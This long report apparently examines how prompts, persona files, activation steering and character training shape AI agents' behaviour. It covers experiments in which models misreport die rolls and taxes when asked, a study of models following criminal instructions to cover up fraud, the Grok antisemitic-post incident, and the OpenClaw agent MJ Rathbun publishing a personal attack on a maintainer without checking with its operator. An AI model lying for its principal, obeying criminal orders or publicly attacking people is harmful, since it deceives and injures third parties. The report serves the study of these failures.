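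Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap between people and models to moral cost, which a human agent bears and a machine doesn't. The detailed tax results in the working-paper version fit this explanation only in part. Human agents and GPT-4 refused to cheat equally often, declaring the full income in 35% of cases. The gap arose because human agents declared part of the income 39% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 4% of the time. When GPT-4 didn't declare the full income, it nearly always declared none.

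### Which prohibitions worked

Köbis and colleagues then added three messages to the die-roll prompts. A general reminder said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. A specific one said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is a form of dishonesty. A prohibition said, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They tested each message in two places, the system prompt and the end of the principal's own instruction. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with any of the six additions. The table shows the percentage of fully dishonest requests that the other models still carried out in full.

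| Added message | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 | 79 |
| System prompt, general reminder | 96 | 98 | 93 |
| System prompt, specific reminder | 95 | 98 | 95 |
| System prompt, prohibition | 92 | 90 | 83 |
| End of instruction, general reminder | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| End of instruction, specific reminder | 53 | 71 | 79 |
| End of instruction, prohibition | 3 | 0 | 40 |

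Only the prohibition at the end of the instruction made all three models mostly honest. In the tax task, the equivalent prohibition in the same place reduced full compliance to 18% or less in every model. Llama 3.3 cheated more often with either reminder in its system prompt than with no message, but each figure is based on only 55 requests, so some of the increase could be chance.

The system prompt had surprisingly little effect, given that developers commonly expect it to influence a model more than the user's text does. Messages at the end of the instruction may have had more effect because the model read them last, right after the request to cheat, but the experiment didn't vary place and order separately. The prohibition also seemed to come from the principal, who was then asking for a lie and forbidding it in the same message. A model that reported honestly may have been obeying the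 later and firmer of the two orders, without any general reluctance to lie.

This limits the practical value of the result. A person who wants to cheat won't add a rule against it. A company could append one automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to foresee each task in which users might cheat and write a suitable rule for it.

### Newer models

All four models are old, and searches found no 2026 replication on current models. The closest recent test is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which instructed 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted.

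Claude Sonnet 3.5 appears in both studies, and it helped with almost every die-roll lie but not with covering up serious crimes. A model's refusal of a grave request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a petty one, and GPT-5.2 might still misreport dice rolls. The researchers also developed the scenario through exploratory tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which they looked for a setting that produced this behaviour. The rates show that some recent models will follow criminal instructions, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary work.

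### Wishes the author never states

Some free-text instructions openly asked the agent to cheat, and others only hinted at it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* quotes one that ended "please cheat for the maximum". Another participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025). The second instruction doesn't ask for a lie, but a reader who knows the rules can tell what it means, because a false report is the only way to earn more.

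When principals wanted only some cheating on the dice, GPT-4 did what they wanted in about a quarter of cases. It reported honestly about half the time and cheated fully in the remaining quarter or so. Köbis and colleagues sorted these requests by what the principal wanted, not by their wording, so some may have been quite explicit. They think ambiguity is a likely reason for the mixed results. Here too the prompt is an incomplete contract, and the agent may cheat more than its principal intended, or not at all.

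People can also convey what they want without writing anything, through their choice of agent. In a supplementary study, people chose between agents after seeing their past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

All this makes it hard to assign blame afterwards. As Rahwan says in the interview, a log might record that a user asked an agent to "maximize my profit", but not whether the user meant it innocently. Similarly, a merchant could have written the pricing instructions described earlier in good faith or in the hope of keeping prices high.

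Suppose Dana tells her agent to sell her bicycle for as much as it can, and the frame has a hairline crack. She may not have thought about the crack, or she may be glad not to mention it. The agent receives the same text either way. If she wants an honest sale, the prohibition results suggest she should add an instruction specific to this task, such as "Tell every buyer about the crack", rather than a general request to be ethical.

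### Small stakes and a single task

Lying about all ten rolls gained a participant only 25 cents. Larger sums would make cheating more tempting but also more serious, so cheating rates could rise or fall. Human agents also gave up little by refusing to cheat. An agent who was asked for ten sixes and reported these rolls honestly would match the request only twice, losing 40 of a possible 50 cents, and only one of each agent's four instructions counted towards the bonus. A worker who could lose a job by refusing might comply far more often than 42% of the time, which would narrow the gap between people and models.

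The participants were people in the United States recruited through Prolific, an online platform. They saw the rolls on a screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private. In the tax task, the researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people because their instructions made no sense for it. Often, these people had asked the agent to apply or change the tax. Outside an experiment, an agent would have to act on such instructions too.

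Each instruction covered one short task with no colleagues, customers or repeated dealings. The tasks also left out the most common situation, in which the principal's goal can be met honestly or dishonestly. In the die-roll task, "maximize profit" can only mean false reports, whereas a seller's agent could raise its profit by finding a buyer who will pay more, bargaining better or lying about the goods. The experiments show that models often lie when the principal asks for it, but they did not test how often models would choose to lie when an honest method might also work.

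## Setting the same traits by activation steering or training

The effects of a persona prompt are hard to interpret. An agent with a generous persona may give away more money because it is obeying an implied order, playing a part or responding to one particular word. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by keeping the same ordinary prompt and changing the model instead. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Further training adjusts the model's parameters, so the change carries over to later conversations. If either method makes the agent more generous, the wording of the prompt can't explain the difference.

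### How to make a persona vector

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A persona vector is a list of the same length that captures how activations differ between answers that show a trait and answers that don't. Chen and colleagues used such vectors in 2025 to detect and control traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sun and Zhang adapted the method to games, using Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers. They made their vector for altruism in five steps:

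1. They described what an altruistic answer looks like and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
2. Qwen answered each dilemma under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest, which gave 500 answers.
3. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic prompt led to a score of at least 50 and the selfish prompt to a lower one.
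4. They averaged the activations over each answer, subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one in every pair, and took the mean of these differences. This is the vector v.
5. While the model played a game under an ordinary prompt, they added a multiple of v to its activation h at layer 20:

h' = h + a · v

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for altruistic answers and (1, 2) for selfish ones. The difference, v, is then (2, −1). Steering with a = 0.5 adds half of v, which changes an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), and the later layers compute the next word from the new numbers. A negative a moves the activation in the opposite direction.

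The vector v can also measure a trait, because activations that point in the same direction as v get a higher score. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised this score, so prompting and steering seem to act partly on the same thing inside the model. Prompts that encouraged selfishness barely changed it. Either the model was selfish by default, or the vector doesn't represent selfishness well.

### Generosity, forgiveness and expectations

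In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a = 3. Its offers also rose in two other games about dividing money. Its explanations in the dictator game used the word "utility" less often, falling from 1.5 times per answer at a = −3 to 0.02 times at a = 3.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. Down to a = −2, the model became slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering made it offer more in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line inside the model. Strong steering in any direction might also disturb the model and raise its offers, which would explain part of the $55. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help check this. At extreme values, the model also gave reasons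 that didn't match its final choice and occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

Steering could change both words and choices, but by very different amounts. In a game where the model had earlier cost the other player $100 and could now make amends, altruism ratings tripled between a = 0 and a = 5, while the amount it paid rose by only half.

The forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but act less so. The clearest case was a trust game, where any money the model sends triples in value and a partner who has already betrayed it decides how much to return. Under strong steering, the model talked about carefully rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the partner's difficulties and pointed to the possible gain. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers used to make the vector, and it may have scored forgiving talk higher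 than forgiving conduct. This can't be the whole explanation, because the altruism vector was made the same way and did change how much the model gave.

Sun and Zhang also made vectors for the model's expectations of others. They reversed the games so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it. The expectation vectors shifted these predictions further, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. The model therefore seems to represent its own altruism and other people's altruism partly separately, though the representations overlap.

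A persona prompt can't easily change an agent's expectations of others without also making it kinder, because a trusting character tends to be kind as well. The altered prisoner's dilemma described earlier would be a good test of whether a steering vector can. A vector that changes only expectations should make a self-interested agent cooperate more in that game but not in the ordinary dilemma.

### Training an agent to be cautious with its own money

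Steering requires access to the model's internals every time it runs. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train the model itself to be risk-averse. The idea comes from Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who argue that a badly aligned but risk-averse AI agent would accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on taking far more.

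The study's target was a specific degree of caution. For a gain or loss of x dollars, the agent's utility should be

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

With this formula, a fair coin toss for $0 or $10 has a certainty equivalent of about $4.88, close to its average value of $5. A toss for $0 or $100 is worth about $38. A toss for $0 or $10,000 is worth only about $69, and raising the prize to a billion dollars adds almost nothing. The certainty equivalent levels off as the prize grows, whereas under the earlier formula for risk aversion it grows in proportion to the prize. This leveling off would make such an agent cheap to pay.

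Dhoot and colleagues wrote the trait as a constitution, a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements. Of the twelve versions they made, half described an identity ("I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control") and half described procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control…"). The versions also differed in how many worked examples of gambles they included and whether they listed values of the utility function.

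Training then copied the effect of this text into the model's parameters. The original model wrote answers without the constitution (the student), and the same model with the constitution in its system prompt (the teacher) scored them. Training moved the student's probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. The 960 training questions were open-ended, such as whether to take a 20% raise at a less secure job, and none asked for a choice between gambles with stated odds.

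The main test did use such menus, with stakes from medium to astronomical. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the option that the target formula favours. For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues also used three methods to train the models on worked answers to low-stakes questions in the test's own format.

| Model | Untrained | Constitution in prompt | Trained on constitution | Best method using worked answers |
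|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 85 | 54 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 86 | 39 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 87 | 86 | 66 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 88 | 91 | 89 |

All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but training reproduced the effect fully only in the Gemma models. The training figures are also higher than is typical, because they come from the best of the twelve constitutions for each model. On Gemma-4-31B, results for the twelve ranged from 45% to 91%, with the identity versions averaging 80% and the procedural ones 57%.

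Dhoot and colleagues explain this with the persona selection account, in which "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the whole character, while a rule applies to one kind of situation. That may be right, but even the identity versions included the utility formula and an instruction to write out the calculations, so the result doesn't show that a plain description of a cautious character would be enough.

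The training also had a serious fault that the 91% doesn't reflect. Dhoot and colleagues gave the models 64 choices in which an agent with the target preferences should take a favourable gamble. The trained Gemma-4-31B refused every gamble, although the same model took all of them when the constitution was in its prompt. When asked to divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, the trained model never put anything into the gamble. It had learned to avoid gambles rather than how much caution to show, and at high stakes both usually lead to the same answer.

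The Qwen models, by contrast, scored poorly on the menus but averaged 90% and 95% on four new versions of the task, which included acting through a software tool and reading odds given in words. The models trained on worked answers scored between 46% and 57% on these versions. The Qwen models may have learned to do the calculation but had no room to do it in the menu test, where the prompt for every model included an instruction to think briefly and not explain its calculations. The new versions had no such instruction. In the budget task, the trained Qwen models typically wrote thousands of words or word fragments before answering, while the trained Gemma-4-31B wrote two.

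### Whose money, and what kind of caution

Transfer to other resources was uneven. The best constitution raised Gemma-4-31B's rate of target choices from 23% to 81% when the stakes were hours of computing time, but had no effect when the stakes were human lives. When the money belonged to a user, the constitution raised the rate only from 21% to 26%, while the strongest method using worked answers raised it to 81%.

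Dhoot and colleagues count the cautious choice as correct in all these tests, so the constitution appears to do worse when the money belongs to users. But under the constitution, the model was supposed to be cautious only with its own resources and to follow a user's attitude to risk with theirs. If Dana wanted an agent to take reasonable risks with her savings, the model with the lower score might serve her better.

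The study's results show another gap between what a model says and what it chooses. When asked whether cautious statements were things it would say, Qwen3.8-27B agreed 95% of the time on average after training on the identity constitutions and 66% after training on the procedural ones. Its choices between gambles barely differed, matching the target 34% of the time after identity training and 30% after procedural training.

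### Training on reactions that never state the belief

The constitutions stated the trait outright. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text that hardly ever states a belief can still instil it. They used psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them.

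GPT-4o wrote brief reactions to 173 everyday situations as someone holding one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposites, worthy, lovable or capable. Each belief had about 343 reactions, at most 1.2% of which contained a word naming it. Wu and colleagues trained ten open models on these reactions, one belief at a time. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six reactions to each situation, one for each belief, and counted the reaction with the highest average probability as the model's choice.

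Before training, the models chose each belief one time in six on average. After training, they chose the belief behind their training text on 31% to 41% of questions about things the text hadn't asked about, such as why an event happened. Training on neutral replies didn't reproduce the shift. Training on five of the six beliefs raised choices of that same belief the most, but training on "unlovable" raised choices of "worthless" more.

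The questionnaire may exaggerate how well the models applied the belief to each situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to give each reply after only the prompt "Say something," the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. Much of what the model had learned was a preference for certain kinds of sentences in any situation.

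Tests on unrelated tasks are therefore more informative. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to factual questions. On questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, the "incapable" version gave that option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" one. In Qwen3-8B, the probability was 20.3% for the "incapable" version and 3.6% for the "capable" one. The "incapable" versions were also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong, and the "worthless" versions were less likely than the "worthy" ones to state a need of their own. These tests compare versions with opposite beliefs, so they don't show how much each version had moved from the untrained model.

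Strategic choices matched the theory less closely. In a negotiation task, the "incapable" versions were 18 to 26 percentage points less likely than the "capable" ones to accept an unfavourable division, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues had predicted. In a trust game, the beliefs changed the share of money sent by less than 4 percentage points. An agent can therefore carry a belief over to new tasks without bargaining as a person with that belief would.

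Training also separated self and others less than Sun and Zhang's vectors might suggest. After training on their own reactions, models changed their judgements about other people nearly as much as their judgements about themselves. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the models' judgements about Sam changed a little more than their judgements about themselves. Models may represent self and others partly separately, but training on ordinary text changes judgements about both.

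### Training on solved games

Another approach is to train directly on good decisions. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) began by testing GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people in an earlier experiment, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Yet it predicted that other first movers would cooperate only about half the time.

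Lu and colleagues first tried system prompts that described the agent as purely self-interested or as moral. Cooperation stayed high under both, and the agents' choices still didn't respond to payoffs the way a self-interested or moral agent's would. However, the agents had to answer in at most 20 characters, so they had no space to reason through their choices.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o on a small set of these games with step-by-step solutions. One version maximised its own expected payoff. The other maximised

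½ · (its expected payoff given its beliefs about others) + ½ · (its payoff if the other player followed the same strategy)

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if everyone acted the same way. In the simple prisoner's dilemma from the start, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1.5q + 1.5 to the moral agent and defecting is worth 2q + 1. Cooperating is better for every q below 1, so this agent cooperates even with someone it expects to defect.

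The self-interested and moral versions of GPT-4o both moved towards their intended preferences in the games, and the training also changed the prices they set in a task with two sellers. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the untrained GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level, the self-interested version set lower prices and the moral version set the lowest, though all were above the competitive level. Under a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged much less. The untrained model's prices differed most between the two prompts.

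The moral version's low prices are odd because its utility function favours high ones. If the other seller copied its price, both would earn more by charging above the competitive level. Undercutting makes sense only if being moral includes concern for customers, which the formula doesn't include. The training examples also described the agent's identity and goals, so the model may have learned a general idea of a moral agent along with the formula. If so, training on explicit preferences can introduce unstated traits, as personas do.

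### Prompt, steering and training compared

Effect sizes are hard to compare across these studies because they depend on how strongly researchers steer the model or how long they train it. Wu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they also used a prompt to give models the same belief. The table shows the difference between the "incapable" and "capable" versions in percentage points.

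| Behaviour and model | Training | One sentence | Persona description | Persona and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| "I don't know", Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| "I don't know", Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| "I don't know", Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Giving up, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 18.2 |
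| Giving up, Qwen3-8B | 20.9 | 32.0 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Giving up, Gemma-4-E4B | 10.0 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Giving up, Qwen3.5-9B | 10.5 | 21.2 | 27.2 | 19.5 |

With two other tasks included (stating a need and stopping after being told an answer was wrong), a one-sentence prompt had a larger effect than training in 9 of 16 comparisons. Adding 16 examples to the persona description strengthened its effect in 7 comparisons and weakened it in 9. So neither training nor a longer prompt is inherently stronger than a single sentence. The exception is Qwen3-8B, where prompts hardly changed how often it said "I don't know" or stopped trying after being told it was wrong.

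Wu and colleagues steered the original model by adding the average difference between a trained model's activations and its own. This shifted its questionnaire answers by at most 30% to 60% as much as training did, depending on the model, so a single direction accounts for a good part of the belief but not all of it. Steering isn't necessarily weaker in general, since Sun and Zhang used it to more than triple the money their model gave away.

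A clearer advantage of training is that its effects persist. When Wu and colleagues removed the system prompt used in training or replaced it with one for a helpful assistant, the models kept 44% to 88% of the shift on the questionnaire. A persona prompt stops working if someone leaves it out, and steering works only while someone keeps adding the vector. Persistence also makes a mistake harder to undo, as with Gemma-4-31B's refusal of every good gamble.

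How well training generalises depends on the model as well as the method. Training on a constitution carried over to new formats better than training on worked answers in the Qwen models, but not in the Gemma models. With prompts, researchers can also mistake similar wording for a changed belief. After Wu and colleagues accounted for how closely each questionnaire reply resembled the training text, the specific effect of a persona description almost disappeared, while that of training remained. But the same descriptions also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks, so matching words can't explain all of their effect.

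Some side effects come from the trait and others from the method. Most of the models said "I don't know" to questions they could answer, whether they were prompted or trained to hold the belief, which suggests that the belief itself caused this. Training on neutral replies to everyday events, with no core belief involved, made two models suggest less often that distressed users seek help, by 33 and 23 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this change to training a model to speak as an ordinary person.

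The most consistent side effect that Dhoot and colleagues found was a stronger preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later, and both kinds of cause may contribute to it. In Qwen3.8-27B, this preference rose from 33% of answers to between 68% and 78% after training on the risk-averse constitutions, and to 53% after training on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection. In Gemma-4-31B, every risk-averse constitution strengthened the preference, but the unrelated character did not. To find out what a trait has changed, a developer therefore needs to train a second model on an unrelated character and compare the two. Some side effects are beneficial. Training on solved games improved GPT-4o's results on tests of bias and of resistance to attempts to bypass its safety rules.

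## Deployed systems: Grok in July 2025 and the agent MJ Rathbun

In the experiments described so far, researchers could rerun an agent with a different prompt or a retrained model. When an agent misbehaves in public, people usually see it happen once and must work out the cause from whatever records exist. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Many people blamed a prompt in both cases, but the kinds of evidence for that are very different.

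### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Anyone on X can type "@grok" in a post, and Grok replies in public. xAI publishes the system prompt behind these replies and changed it in early July 2025. PolitiFact notes that Musk had complained for weeks about Grok "parroting legacy media". One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as long as it could substantiate them. Users soon noticed more partisan answers, including one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*), and worse answers followed within hours.

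| Date in July 2025 (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 4–7 | xAI adds the lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims |
| 7, about 11 p.m. | A code update starts adding a set of old instructions |
| 8 | Grok posts antisemitic replies and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
| 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables Grok on X |
| After the posts | xAI deletes the old instructions and withdraws the "politically incorrect" line |
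| 11 | xAI has a new prompt in place and apologises that night |
| 15 | xAI restores a prompt that allows politically incorrect answers |

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company said that the added instructions were live for 16 hours and that it had stopped using them. It said it had traced the behaviour to three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and to "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The web page *groks instructies* reproduces the full set of eleven lines. Some of the other lines were harmless, such as a ban on including links.

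### How matching the post could override other values

Unlike an instruction to stay polite, which means much the same in every conversation, Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of a post depended on what the post's author wrote, so strangers on X could partly determine Grok's persona. The instruction did no harm when Grok replied to a friendly question, but when Grok replied to a thread full of slurs, it was close to a request for more slurs.

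According to xAI, the instruction led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts above responding responsibly or refusing. The selection account described at the start of this report suggests how this could happen. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the odds that Grok speaks as a hateful character start at 1 to 1,000, and each hateful post in a thread is three times as likely if the next speaker is also hateful. The posts reveal little about Grok's own character when it only has to answer them, but when it has to write like another participant, each post counts as evidence. Five hateful posts then raise the odds to 243 to 1,000, a probability of about 20%, and eight raise the probability to about 87%. A model could therefore behave well in most threads and terribly in a few.

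The position of the instructions may have mattered too. xAI said the update "appended" them, which suggests they came last. In the die-roll experiments, an order to report honestly worked best at the end of the prompt.

Musk gave a similar explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. These replies make other causes more plausible, although they don't refute xAI's account, because the tone of a thread might still have prompted them.

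### The published line, or the training

The most obvious alternative explanation is the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added on purpose. It resembles one of the three lines that xAI blamed, since both encourage Grok to say things that others will find offensive. If that line contributed to the posts, the deliberate one probably had some effect too. xAI also had a reason to prefer blaming a faulty code update, which is less embarrassing than a deliberate editorial choice.

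The timing doesn't show which instructions caused the posts, because the published line and the old instructions were both active on 8 July and xAI then removed both. Only xAI's ablations could separate their effects, and the company published its conclusion without the results. It didn't say how often Grok produced hateful replies with each line removed, or whether any of the three old lines was enough by itself. Testing all 16 combinations of those three lines and the published line would show whether the old lines caused the posts alone or only in combination with the published one.

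Some evidence suggests a combination of causes. xAI had used the old instructions before, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a prompt from two months earlier with a similar warning against deferring to mainstream authority or media. If Grok had the same three lines in its prompt that spring and did not praise Hitler, something else must have changed by July.

However, the published line was probably not enough by itself to cause the incident. xAI kept the same permission in the prompt of Grok 4, its next model, and restored it for the public Grok a week after the incident. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* covers these later changes and mentions no second incident. This is weak evidence, because xAI had changed other parts of the prompt by then.

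PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated scandals to its training material as well as its instructions, whereas xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Both could be right. If xAI's account is accurate, the same model behaved acceptably without the old instructions, so the instructions made Grok behave worse on 8 July than on 7 July. But another company's chatbot might have refused to join in when given the same three lines, in which case training would explain the difference between the two chatbots. xAI replayed the threads that had triggered the posts, but only to check that its repaired system no longer responded badly. Running the same threads and instructions on several companies' models would show how much depended on Grok's training.

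### Forty-one political questions

According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters tested Grok's published system prompts by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the versions xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

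By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This is good evidence that the prompts changed the political positions Grok expressed, because the reporters varied the prompts themselves and had no stake in xAI's explanation. The positions that didn't move also suggest that training limits what a prompt can do. However, the dated prompts differed in several lines, so the comparison doesn't show which lines caused the shift. It also can't explain the antisemitic posts, because the reporters asked survey questions, with no hateful thread for Grok to match, and used xAI's official prompts without the old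 instructions that had been included by mistake.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a company has changed its prompt, even when the prompt is secret. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same questions in two batches, turned the answers into embeddings and measured how similar the two batches were on average. They then shuffled the answers between the batches many times. They concluded that someone had changed the prompt if the real batches were less alike than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In a test based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the method classified all 50 pairs correctly, 37 with a change and 13 without. The method doesn't show which line changed or whether the change did harm.

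Grok 4 also showed similar behaviour for a different reason. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, although nothing in its system prompt told it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports Simon Willison's explanation that the model "knows" xAI built it and Musk owns xAI. Its identity as xAI's model was apparently enough to make it treat Musk's views as ones to follow.

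### A persona in a text file

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer and keeps it working without a person at the keyboard. The user picks the model and describes the agent in text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that AGENTS.md contains the operating rules and SOUL.md contains the persona, tone and boundaries. OpenClaw loads both at the start of a session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using SOUL.md for things like opinions, humour and bluntness. In this report's terms, SOUL.md is mainly a persona prompt, though the default version also includes instructions.

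In February 2026 the agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project required a human contributor. As Willison (2026) describes, the agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) says that the agent had researched him and got obvious facts wrong. The agent later posted an apology but left the accusations online.

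The persona file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down". Shambaugh connects these lines, and others about strong opinions, resourcefulness and free speech, with the way the agent treated a routine rejection as an injustice and fought back in public.

But the agent's post went against other lines in the file. One made brevity mandatory, with a single sentence wherever that would do, but the agent wrote 1,100 words. The file's only "real rule" was a crude ban on being obnoxious, which the post clearly broke. The file has so many lines that a reader who already knows what happened can find one to match almost anything. If the agent had only sent Shambaugh a one-line joke, people could have pointed to the lines about humour and brevity.

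The instructions missing from Rathbun's file may matter as much as those it contained. The default version tells the agent to ask before acting externally when in doubt and to be careful with anything public, but Rathbun's file had neither instruction. A general ban on bad behaviour is a poor substitute for a specific rule about publishing, as the die-roll experiments also suggest.

### What the operator said

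The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a "social experiment". The operator described telling the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

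If this account is true, the persona is only one possible cause of the post about the rejection. The order to blog gave the agent a place to publish and a habit of doing so. The short replies taught it not to check with anyone, the opposite of the default rule. An agent with a modest, friendly persona and the same orders might also have written about the rejection, though perhaps less angrily.

Shambaugh also analysed the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The agent worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the accusations eight hours in. Nobody types for that long, so software must have done most of the work, but the operator could have ordered the attack in one private message, which the GitHub record would not show. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the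 operator directed or approved the post at 20%, and that a person wrote or manually prompted it while posing as an agent at 5%. These are careful guesses by the person the post attacked, and the operator's testimony supports them only if the operator is honest.

Nobody has said which model wrote the post. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Not knowing the model is a large gap, because the model often mattered more than the persona in the game experiments.

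The agent could also have edited the file. Like OpenClaw's default, Rathbun's file invited the agent to update it and asked the agent to tell the user about any change. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added, or whether they later changed. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read like a model's work. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up ideas there.

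This makes it hard to tell whether the combative lines in the file caused the agent's behavior or whether the agent was already combative and wrote them itself. The operator also released the file after the incident, without a dated history of changes, so it may not match the version the agent used when it wrote the post.

### What a single incident can show about cause

If the operator's account is true, the Rathbun incident shows that an agent with an ordinary-looking persona, and no elaborate trick to disable its safety training, can publish a personal attack on a stranger. One incident can't show how often this happens, or that a different persona would have prevented it.

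Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, report that Moltbook alone hosted over 200,000 verified agents. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing such an attack, whatever its persona file contained, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000, or about 86%. Journalists would write about that agent, and readers who searched its file for an explanation would quite likely find one, because many people give their agents colourful personas.

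If a persona caused the attack, the agent would probably have behaved differently without it. xAI's ablations could test this kind of claim for Grok, although outsiders have to trust the company's report. Far more of the raw material is public for Rathbun, including the file, the blog posts and the activity record, but there is no second run to compare with the first. More detail about that one run can make the explanation more convincing, but it can't replace the missing comparison.

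### Testing the persona file itself

A later study by Wilson and colleagues compared agents with different SOUL.md files. They ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in this file. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment, while an agent with an explainer persona averaged 261 and one told to speak rarely averaged 9. An agent with a contrarian persona used about three times as many phrases of disagreement per sentence as the default agent.

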